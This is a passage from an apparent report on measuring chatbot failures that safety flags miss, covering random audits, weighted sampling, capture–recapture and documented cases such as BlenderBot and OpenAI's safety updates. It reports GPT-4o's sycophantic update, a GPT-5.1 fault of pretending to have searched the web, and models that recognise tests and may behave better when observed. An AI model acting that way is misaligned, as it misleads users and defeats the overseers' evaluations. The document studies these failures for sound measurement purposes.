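A chatbot developer can fall into the same loop by assigning reviewers to subjects based on how many failures they found in each last month. If reviewers read mostly fraud conversations, most of the failures they find will concern fraud. The developer should compare failures per conversation read, not total failures. Ensign and colleagues' correction works in a similar way. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the program keeps each crime discovered there with 10% probability and each crime discovered in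 the other area with 90% probability.

Their model assumes that residents' reports match the true crime rates. Chatbot users' reports probably match failure rates less closely. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports at the image-sharing platform Pinterest and the share of views that went to forbidden content. They note that users leave many harms unreported and that some don't report content they were looking for.

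### Random audits

The most dependable remedy is to read conversations drawn by chance. If reviewers read $n$ of $N$ conversations and find $k$ failures, the estimated total and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, are

$$\hat{F} = \frac{N}{n}\,k, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{N}{n}\sqrt{k}$$

In the example, an audit of 10,000 conversations would find about 20 failures, 10 of each kind. The estimated total would be 2,000 failures, with a standard error of about 450 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,200 to 3,100. At three minutes per conversation, the audit would take 500 hours, or 25 hours for each failure found.

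That is enough to show that the 850 flagged failures are only part of the total, but not to measure the effect of training. A second audit after the first round would find about 10 failures. Even if the failure rate hadn't changed, a difference as large as 20 versus 10 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Two audits of 50,000 conversations, with about 100 failures in the first and 50 in the second, would leave little doubt, but each would take 2,500 hours.

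Reviewers can save some of that time by auditing only unflagged conversations, since triage has already covered the rest. In the example, the unflagged conversations contain 1,150 failures, so a sample of 10,000 should contain 11 or 12, most of them gradual. Adding the estimate of unflagged failures to the 850 known ones gives a total with a standard error of about 340 instead of 450.

An audit requires no assumption about how the flags work, but reviewers must be able to recognise failures. If they notice only half of the gradual failures, the estimated total will be about 1,500. The sample also covers only conversations that the developer is allowed to read, which can exclude business customers' conversations.

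Language models can read far more conversations than people can. Dobi and colleagues report that LLM labelling cut Pinterest's cost per label by about 95%. But a judge has the same trouble with rare failures as a classifier, and its false alarms distort the count. If the judge catches a share $r$ of failures and wrongly marks a share $f$ of good conversations, the measured rate $\theta_L$ and the true rate $\theta$ are related by

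$$\theta_L = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.001$, the judge would mark about 2,800 conversations before training and 1,900 afterwards. The number of failures halves, but the judge's count falls by only a third. A developer who knows $r$ and $f$ can recover the true rates with the second formula. But to estimate $r$, people have to read a sample of the conversations that the judge passed, which brings back most of the original work.

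Audits also reveal little about the rarest failures. If a fault occurs in only 10 of the million conversations, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that, in tests of fine-tuned models, direct sampling with a fixed number of labels found no failures for most targets. Such faults still matter for a popular chatbot because, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, widespread use makes it likely that events nobody saw during development will become prominent after release.

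### Sampling by classifier score

Reviewers will find more failures if they read more of the conversations that a classifier considers risky. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer gives each conversation a known chance of selection, $\pi_i$, and counts each failure in the sample as $1/\pi_i$ failures:

$$\hat{F} = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure with a one-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50 failures, because on average 49 similar ones went unread. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

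Pinterest has used a version of this method every day for more than a year. Its chance of selecting a post is proportional to

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views and $s_j$ the classifier's risk score. The developer chooses $\nu$ and $\gamma$ to set how strongly each affects selection. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the chance above zero for every post. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

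Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, $\gamma = 1$ made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone did. With $\gamma = 4$, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with $\gamma = 1$, because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the estimate. A less accurate classifier also widened the interval, by up to 63%, but didn't bias the estimate.

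The method may help less with the failures that flags miss. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations in the example contain 900 of the blunt failures and only 100 of the gradual ones. Reviewers read half of these and 5,000 of the remaining 990,000, so a failure counts as 2 in the first group and 198 in the second. Compared with a random audit of the same size, the results would be:

| | Failures found | Standard error, all failures | Standard error, gradual failures |
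|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 20 | 450 | 320 |
| Sampling by score | 505 | 450 | 420 |

Reviewers would find 25 times as many failures, but the estimate of the total would be no more precise, and the estimate for gradual failures would be worse. Most of the uncertainty comes from low-scoring conversations, and reviewers would read only half as many of them. If the classifier also put 900 of the gradual failures in the top group, the standard error for the total would fall to about 200. Sampling by score is therefore a good way to collect training examples, but it measures missed failures well only if the classifier gives them fairly high scores.

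### Failures that never receive a flag

A developer could weight the existing flags instead of doing the extra reading, but only if it knew how likely each kind of failure was to be flagged. In the example, the 800 flagged blunt failures each had an 80% chance of a flag, so each counts as 1.25 failures, for a total of 1,000. The 50 flagged gradual failures each had a 5% chance, so each counts as 20, which also totals 1,000. In Pinterest's method, the developer knows the selection chances because it chose them. Here, it would need a source other than the flags for the 5%.

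The method breaks down completely for a type of failure that is never flagged. On average, a failure with selection chance $\pi_i$ adds

$$\pi_i \times \frac{1}{\pi_i} = 1$$

to the estimate, which is why the method works. If $\pi_i$ is zero, the failure never enters the sample and adds nothing, and no weight can change that. With no flags on gradual failures, the estimate would be 800/0.8 = 1,000, half the true total, and nothing in the flagged data would suggest that anything was missing.

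A tiny chance of being flagged is almost as bad as none. If there were 1,000 gradual failures and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged, there would be a 37% chance that none were caught, and the estimate for that type would be zero. Otherwise the estimate would be 1,000, 2,000 or more, depending on how many were caught. *ALE* found both errors in comparable estimates for language models. When the sampling rarely reached the failures, the estimates fell far below the true count, or far above it if a single rare failure dominated the estimate.

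De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a remedy for cases that experts never select. If experts consistently make the same decision about some kind of case, developers can treat that decision as the true label. This is reasonable for a hotline with knowledgeable workers who agree that certain calls need no investigation. It would be a mistake with chatbot flags, because the classifier consistently misses gradual failures that it can't detect, and the developer would be labelling bad replies as good.

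Some randomness in who gets selected is a better remedy. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would detain, so their outcomes become visible. In New York City, bail judges are assigned almost at random. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used this in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* to correct for the missing outcomes, which made their algorithms' predictions more accurate.

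A developer can create similar variation by lowering the classifier's threshold for a random 1% of traffic. Reviewers would then also see conversations that score just below the usual threshold, but still none that score below the lowered one. Lowering the threshold to zero would send them all of that 1%, which amounts to a random audit.

### Comparing two sources of flags

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Few marked fish in the second catch suggest a large population. The same method, capture–recapture, can estimate the number of failures from two sources of flags. If the classifier finds $n_1$ failures, users report $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both lists, Chapman's version of the formula is

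$$\hat{F} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

It takes very little work, since the developer already has both lists and only needs to triage the flags and match the lists by conversation. But it assumes that being in one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being in the other.

The next table applies the formula to the 2,000 failures in the example. The classifier finds 850 of them, and the rows differ in how often we assume users report each of the two kinds of failure. Within each kind, classifier flags and user reports are independent.

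| Users report | User reports | In both lists | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of blunt, 10% of gradual | 200 | 85 | 1,990 |
| 10% of blunt, 2% of gradual | 120 | 81 | 1,250 |
| 5% of blunt, 10% of gradual | 150 | 45 | 2,790 |

If both sources mostly catch blunt failures, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if users notice what the classifier misses, because the lists then overlap too little. The developer can't tell from the two lists which case applies.

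Sources can also overlap too little because one makes the other unnecessary. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the example of searching for citations by label and by name. An author who has cited a result by its label has no need to cite it by name, so the formula gives too high a total. Similarly, chatbot users who complain in their next message may not also press thumbs-down.

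The first row of the table is nearly right even though the classifier is much more likely to flag blunt failures, because only one source needs to sample failures evenly, and a random audit does this by design. An audit that found 20 failures, 8 or 9 of them already flagged, would give an estimated recall of about 42.5%.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture–recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, in a system where the true number was known. Theodoro deliberately interrupted the logging software and planned 300 runs of the main experiment, of which 23 were set aside for integrity problems. The 95% confidence interval contained the true count in 269 of the remaining 277 runs. If the 23 excluded runs count as misses, the success rate is just under 90%, too low to show that the method met its 90% target.

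The good result depended on a record of the system's final state, which showed what the agents had changed. With only the two activity logs, which lost records at the same times, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. Two classifiers trained on similar data would probably also share blind spots, so a developer should compare sources that are as different as possible.

In one of Theodoro's simulations, records of actions that left no trace in the final state were a fifth more likely to be missing than other records. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so nobody could have seen the problem from the output.

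### Bounds without assumptions

A developer who can't defend any of these assumptions can still work out the lowest and highest possible number of failures. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains the method, which the economist Charles Manski developed for surveys that lose track of some participants. It replaces the unknown failure rate among unflagged conversations with 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper:

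$$P(Y{=}1, S{=}1) \;\le\; P(Y{=}1) \;\le\; P(Y{=}1, S{=}1) + P(S{=}0)$$

If the flags mark 1,700 of the million conversations in the example and reviewers confirm 850 of those as failures, the full set contains between 850 and 999,150 failures, so recall could be anywhere from below 0.1% to 100%.

More flagged data won't narrow this range. Molinari emphasises that a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't supply the missing labels, which require a different kind of data. Assuming that unflagged conversations fail as often as flagged ones with the same $X$ would reduce the range to a single value, but we can't test that assumption with the flagged data.

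If reviewers audit 10,000 unflagged conversations and find 12 failures, a 95% confidence interval for the total number of failures runs from about 1,470 to 2,940. That range is still wide, but it rules out the possibility that flags catch nearly all failures or almost none.

Even the widest bounds can settle some decisions. If a company's policy allows at most 500 failures per million conversations, 850 confirmed failures are enough to block a release, whatever the unflagged conversations contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) applies this reasoning to algorithms that make decisions about people. For some measures of accuracy and fairness, it is sometimes possible to construct a replacement algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. In other cases, comparing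 two algorithms requires assumptions about the missing labels.

### When a biased sample is good enough

A training set can be useful without being representative. Its purpose is to change the model's behaviour, and a few well-chosen examples may do that better than a random sample.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) gives some support to this argument. Training on all 40,000 of its safety examples reduced the success rate of attacks on the model to between 1.0% and 2.5%. The best selection method made the model about as safe with only 700 examples, while selection by keywords needed 21,566 and selection by an LLM judge needed 5,616. Flags resemble keyword and LLM-judge selection more than the best method. The three benchmarks also measured safety in general, so they don't show whether the model improved on the kinds of failure that a selection method overlooks.

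Evidence from other fields is mixed as well. Heckman found signs of important selection bias in estimates of how much women work, but little in estimates of their hourly wages. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' real hotline data, a model trained only on investigated calls gave fairly low risk scores to the calls that workers confidently dismissed, as it should have. In a partly artificial version of the data, where workers investigated only the calls most likely to need investigation, the model's predictions did not generalize to the dismissed calls.

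The argument holds for the two kinds of chatbot failure if they have a common cause and the replacement responses address it. If the chatbot helps with hidden tracking because it has never learned that this is forbidden, blunt examples may teach it the rule for both. If it has learned the rule but stops applying it over a long, friendly conversation, more blunt examples probably won't help much. The replacement responses also need to teach the reason for the rule, not just a reaction to alarming words, which gradual conversations lack. Bianchi and colleagues' models learned to refuse harmful questions but complied with the same requests phrased as instructions, which shows that training can fail to carry over even when the form changes only slightly.

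Flag counts alone can't show whether the correction has generalised. If training removed 90% of both kinds of failure in the example, flagged failures would fall from 850 to 85, and 200 failures would remain in total. If it removed 90% of the other kind but only 10% of the gradual failures, flagged failures would still fall to 125, but 1,000 failures would remain. Recall would stay at 42.5% in the first case and drop to 12.5% in the second, which only an audit or a separate test could reveal.

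The developer can run an easier test by keeping the 50 flagged gradual failures out of training. It trains a copy of the model on only the 800 blunt ones, then has the copy reply to the 50 gradual conversations. If the copy still fails in about 45 of them, blunt examples are not enough, and the developer needs to find or write gradual ones. If it fails in only five, the correction has generalised, at least to the gradual failures that get flagged. The other 950 may be harder, since the 50 were obvious enough to be flagged.

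## What deployed systems show about failures that flags miss

The blunt and gradual failures in the last section were invented, but public records describe real failures that no flag caught. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a type of failure exists and can get past the flags. Estimating how common it is requires a sample of ordinary traffic, which few developers have published.

### What got past BlenderBot's classifier

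Xu and colleagues found that BlenderBot 3's safety classifier had an F1 score of only 51 on traffic from which it had already blocked every unsafe reply it detected. Its recall on the chatbot's remaining replies should therefore be close to zero. The score probably reached 51 because crowdworkers had also labelled users' messages, which stayed in the data whether or not the classifier had flagged them. About one in ten user messages was inappropriate, compared with one in ninety chatbot replies. The test data excluded the unsafe replies the classifier had caught, whereas Shopify's logs contained only successes.

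Retraining on the labelled conversations raised the score to 98, but the training and test examples came from the same website, the same few months and mostly the same chatbot. The new score shows that a classifier can learn to recognise failures after people have found and labelled examples of them, but there are no labelled examples of the types of failure that nobody has found yet.

Suppose the chatbot drafts 1,000 unsafe replies of the known types and 100 of a new type, and the retrained classifier blocks 98% of the first group and 10% of the second. Users then receive 20 unsafe replies of the known types and 90 of the new one. If the developer labels this traffic and tests the classifier on those 110 replies, the classifier will again appear to catch nothing.

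The retrained classifier went into use on the website. Users who then talked to the original model marked 0.15% of its replies as inappropriate, compared with about 0.1% in the earlier data. That was fewer than 20 flags, too few to show that anything got worse, but there was no sign that the problem had gone away.

### How few inappropriate replies users reported

The BlenderBot data also allow a rough estimate of recall for user reports. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate. At that rate, about 30,400 of all 2.76 million replies would be inappropriate. Users marked 2,272 replies as inappropriate, and crowdworkers agreed that about 1,230 of those were bad, so users reported roughly 4% of the inappropriate replies.

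The 1.1% comes from only about 6,200 replies, around 70 of them inappropriate, so sampling error alone could put recall anywhere from about 3% to 5%.

Xu and colleagues don't explain how they chose those replies. If they took too many from adversarial conversations, inappropriate replies would look more common than they were, and recall would look too low. The published rates are consistent with a random sample, though they don't prove that it was one. Crowdworkers rated 0.59% of replies as inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. For the average to be 1.1%, about 28% of the sample must have come from adversarial conversations, which produced 29% of all the chatbot's replies.

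Two other problems bias the recall estimate in opposite directions. Some of the 1,230 replies were bad for reasons other than being inappropriate, which makes recall look too high. Some users who objected to an inappropriate reply may have picked a different reason from the list, which makes recall look too low. Counting every thumbs-down and every kind of bad reply avoids both problems. By that measure, users reported about 28,600 of 467,000 bad replies, or 6%.

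Recall also differed between the two kinds of conversation:

| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 1,963,000 | 800,000 |
| Inappropriate, according to crowdworkers | 11,600 | 19,200 |
| Marked inappropriate by users | 1,940 | 830 |
| Marked by users and confirmed as bad | 1,090 | 415 |
| Approximate recall | 9% | 2% |

These figures use a second set of flag rates from the paper, which add up to about 2,800 flags instead of 2,272 and give an overall recall of 5%. Users flagged about one reply in a thousand as inappropriate in both standard and adversarial conversations, even though inappropriate replies were four times as common in the adversarial ones. Someone trying to provoke the chatbot may count an offensive reply as a success and see no reason to report it. Most of the inappropriate replies came from adversarial conversations, but most of the confirmed flags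 came from standard ones. A developer who trained on those flags would have few examples of how to answer hostile users.

Users' complaints within a conversation reveal more failures than the feedback button does, but they still miss most of them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 random English conversations from the public WildChat dataset, after excluding hostile and sexually explicit ones. The model found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% had only visible failures, and 9% had both visible and invisible ones.

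Many of those users had no chance to react in the conversation, because 63% of the conversations ended after one reply. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no reaction dropped to 50%. Visible failures were most overrepresented in software development, where people can run the code and see that it doesn't work. Someone who asks for a summary of a historical event may never learn that a date was wrong.

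The 63% failure rate depends on a broad definition that includes plausible answers to a question slightly different from the one the user meant. Two models agreed on 94% of the labels, but they could make the same mistakes. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the prompts, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because the new replies ended the conversations and no user saw them.

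### A fault with no category of its own

A reviewer can confirm a flag only if the written policy recognises the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed every check before release.

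None of the tests that OpenAI required a model to pass before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Scores on the other tests were generally good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who got the new version seemed to like it.

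Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

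User feedback during the A/B test thus didn't reveal the fault, but feedback after release helped to reveal it. OpenAI doesn't say which signals changed its mind. A wider release gives more people a chance to notice a change and discuss it, whereas thumbs-up ratings in a small test only record whether each person liked a reply.

The update had also added users' thumbs up and down as a reward during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. But a model trained to earn thumbs up will probably do well in a test that counts them, so the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting an increase in sycophancy.

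Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about 1,100 of them (0.076%), for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion about being under surveillance. The ratings describe what a conversation could lead someone to believe, and the researchers could rarely observe what happened next.

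In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs up more often than average. Reviewing only negative feedback would miss many of them, just as it would miss the unsafe replies that users praised in Liu, Zhang and Choi's study. A reward model may also miss them, and it could choose a poor replacement response. Sharma and colleagues found that one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the riskier reply.

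### Risk spread over several conversations

Some failures are hard to flag because no single message or conversation looks dangerous. Dana might tell the chatbot about her suspicions on Monday and start a new chat on Tuesday to ask how to turn on location sharing without a notification. A classifier that processes each chat separately would be unlikely to flag the second one, and a reviewer who opened it would see only a question about phone settings.

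OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company tries to catch signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others that are spread across messages or conversations. A model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations where they are relevant, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. The company also trained ChatGPT to give more weight to warning signs that build up within one conversation.

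OpenAI reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

It doesn't give the rates before or after the change. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would cut the unsafe replies by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three-quarters.

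The figures do set an upper limit on the earlier performance. A rate can't exceed 100%, so one that rose by 52% must have started at 66% or lower. So before the update, ChatGPT failed to give the intended reply in at least a third of the cases in that test. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rate was at most 48%. OpenAI designed the tests to imitate difficult, high-risk situations, so these failure rates don't measure how often such failures occur in real traffic.

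The summaries can fail in the same way as other flags. If the model that writes them overlooks the warning signs in Monday's conversation, Tuesday's will again look harmless. The summaries can also contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT cautious with someone who had given no cause for concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

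To repair such a failure, the training example needs to include the earlier context or a summary of it. If a developer stored only Tuesday's chat with a cautious reply, the model would learn to treat ordinary questions about location sharing as suspicious. The developer also needs to add a matching example in which the earlier context is harmless and the chatbot gives a full answer.

### Published incidents and moderation tools

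*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better tools could have caught some of the failures that reached the public. Researchers at the AI-testing company Giskard reviewed more than 700 incidents from news reports, social media and a public database, and found 68 with enough of the conversation to use. They also made a corrected version of each of the 68 by having GPT-4o draft new replies, which people then edited.

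They then ran both versions through ten moderation systems and three general language models. These are some of the results:

| System | Incidents flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| LLMGuard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
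| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

OpenAI's tool missed 60 of the 68 incidents. LLMGuard caught 52 but also flagged 51% of the corrected versions. (The paper gives a false-positive rate of 40%, because it divides by the number of flags instead of the number of harmless conversations.)

Le Jeune and colleagues give three reasons for the misses. Many systems couldn't process a whole conversation, so they missed problems that arose from several messages together. They also had no source of facts to check against, and misinformation was the most common problem, found in more than a third of the incidents. In one, BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. Finally, a general filter doesn't include a company's own rules, such as a ban on promising customers free products.

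Even these detection rates may be too high. For tools that couldn't process a full conversation, the researchers counted an incident as caught if the tool flagged any message, including the user's. A tool could meet that standard by flagging a hostile question, even if it detected nothing wrong in the answer. When testing the corrected versions, the researchers counted only flags on the chatbot's messages.

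The general models also had an advantage because their instructions listed ten types of harm that the researchers had drawn up from these same incidents. A developer monitoring for failures in advance wouldn't have had a list that fit so well, and GPT-4o's sycophancy shows that a failure can go undetected when no category covers it. The results still suggest that a capable model with a detailed policy will find many failures that a standard filter misses. Newer models would probably do better with the same list.

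The incidents are a poor guide to how common each failure is. Nearly 90% mainly damaged a company's reputation, which is expected because the collection was built from public reports. People are more likely to report a chatbot that insults a customer than one that gives slightly wrong tax advice, which the recipient may never discover. The study also can't show that flags failed at the time, because it tested how these tools would have performed, not the tools each company was using.

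### Other ways to find unflagged failures

Random samples of traffic can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such samples with prompts that had caused earlier failures. Before OpenAI releases a new model, the paper's method takes ordinary ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies.

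The researchers checked the forecasts against real traffic after release. For the 13 types of forbidden content whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the random sample got the direction of change right in 12 cases. Forecasts from the earlier failure prompts were right in 7, which is about chance level. The numbers are small and the experiment concerned testing, not training, but it is direct evidence that known failures can give a poor picture of how a new model will behave.

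The method would also have found a new fault in GPT-5.1, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Users would rarely report this, because the answer could look normal. However, this check was retrospective and covered one fairly common fault. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one.

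Like other random audits, this one can miss very rare failures and those in the traffic it excluded, such as conversations with attached files. Outside researchers can apply the method to WildChat, but its conversations are from 2023 and 2024, and forecasts based on them were less accurate.

Developers can find more failures per conversation by searching for signs of trouble. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens and then judge whether ChatGPT was at fault. These conversations were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user gave an ambiguous description of a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The fault became apparent only when the user complained about the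 lost data.

If one conversation in ten gets worse in this way, and those conversations are twice as likely as the others to have a violation, they contain only about 18% of all violations. The search is especially unlikely to find sycophancy, because flattery tends to improve the user's mood.

*Clio* (2024) describes a way to look for missed failures without relying on users' reactions. The system groups Claude conversations by subject, has a model rate how concerning each group is, and compares that rating with how often safety classifiers flag the group. Groups rated concerning but rarely flagged may contain missed failures. The comparison also revealed false alarms, including many requests for help with a CV. A few bad replies in a large, harmless group will hardly change its average, so this approach suits failures concentrated in one subject.

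Lawsuits can reveal months of one person's conversations, which a random sample of single chats would not. One suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. According to the complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. Fortune (2025) reported the allegation that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and argues in a court filing that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

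If the complaint is accurate, the classifier detected the subject many times, but the company and the chatbot failed to respond properly. Some of the 377 flags may have been on supportive replies. Each side in a lawsuit selects the passages that help its case, so a developer should read the whole history before using any of it for training. Lawsuits also arise mostly from severe harm, and only when someone connects it to the chatbot.

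Red-teaming can find failures before users encounter them, but its results depend on what the testers think to try. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many attacks, but after users provoked it into posting abuse in 2016, the company admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used a model to write test questions, in order to widen the search. The questions exposed faults in a chatbot, including that it inappropriately gave out hospitals' real phone numbers.

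Another weakness of artificial tests is that current models can often recognise them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real traffic, it identified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of standard tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass the test and still fail with users.

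The 2022 experiment also relied on a classifier to pick out failing replies. A red team that works this way still needs people to read some of the replies the classifier passes.

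## Whether replies improve after release

Most of the training experiments described so far used small models and prepared test sets. A developer also needs to know whether people get better replies from the released chatbot, but few companies have published figures on that. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress.

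### OpenAI's update for sensitive conversations

The update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, an attachment to the chatbot that harms a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work as a cycle of five steps:

1. Map the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. Measure them with tests, real conversations and user research.
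3. Have outside experts review the definitions and policies.
4. Train the model further and change the product.
5. Measure again and repeat where necessary.

OpenAI used the taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance before and after release. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new reply takes the fear seriously but states that no aircraft can do this. It then offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests people to contact.

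More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Some wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health, and others analysed or rated model replies or gave general advice. The ideal replies resemble what a clinician would write to replace a flagged reply. But OpenAI doesn't say how many there were, whether any were written for flagged conversations, or whether it trained the model to reproduce them.

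OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Any improvement in what users received could therefore have several causes.

### Three sets of figures

OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways:

| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic: fall in replies that did not fully comply | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
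| Clinicians: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |
| Automated tests: compliant replies before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

The production figures are estimates for real conversations, measured against the 15 August version of GPT-5. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% signs of heightened attachment. Because such conversations are rare, OpenAI warns that small changes in method can change its figures considerably.

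The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. The sample sizes for the three subjects add up to 1,814, so they probably include replies from all the models. If half of the 677 replies about psychosis and mania came from each model, and the undesired share fell from 40% to 24%, the 95% confidence interval for the relative fall would be about 24% to 52%. The differences between the three subjects may therefore be due to chance.

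In the automated tests, models graded replies to more than 1,000 conversations on each subject, which OpenAI had picked because they were likely to produce a bad reply. Failures fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, again compared with the August version. In a separate test on long conversations, the latest models stayed over 95% reliable.

### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap between the clinicians' figures and the others may come from the choice of baseline. Suppose clinicians rejected 40% of GPT-4o's replies, 70% of the August version's and 24% of the October version's. The update would then have cut undesired replies by 40% compared with GPT-4o and by 66% compared with the August version. Much of the improvement over the August version would have made up for a decline when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI gives no clinicians' ratings for the August version, so readers can't rule this out.

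Disagreement among the clinicians could also shrink the improvement they measured. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose each reply has a correct rating and each clinician independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two clinicians then agree with probability

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

and a true share $p$ of undesired replies appears in single ratings as

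$$p' = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $A = 0.74$, $e$ is about 0.15. If the true share of undesired replies fell from 30% to 6%, the share measured with single ratings would fall from about 36% to just under 20%, so an 80% reduction would look like a 46% reduction. Combining several ratings of each reply would reduce this effect, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did this.

The automated graders could err in the other direction. In *CounselBench* (2025), 100 mental health professionals graded models' answers to open-ended questions. Language models that graded answers of the same kind systematically overrated them and missed safety concerns that the experts had noticed. OpenAI's graders worked from detailed taxonomies, so they may have done better.

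The production figures may also include the effects of product changes. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% figure to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together.

### What the experts' disagreement means for a target reply

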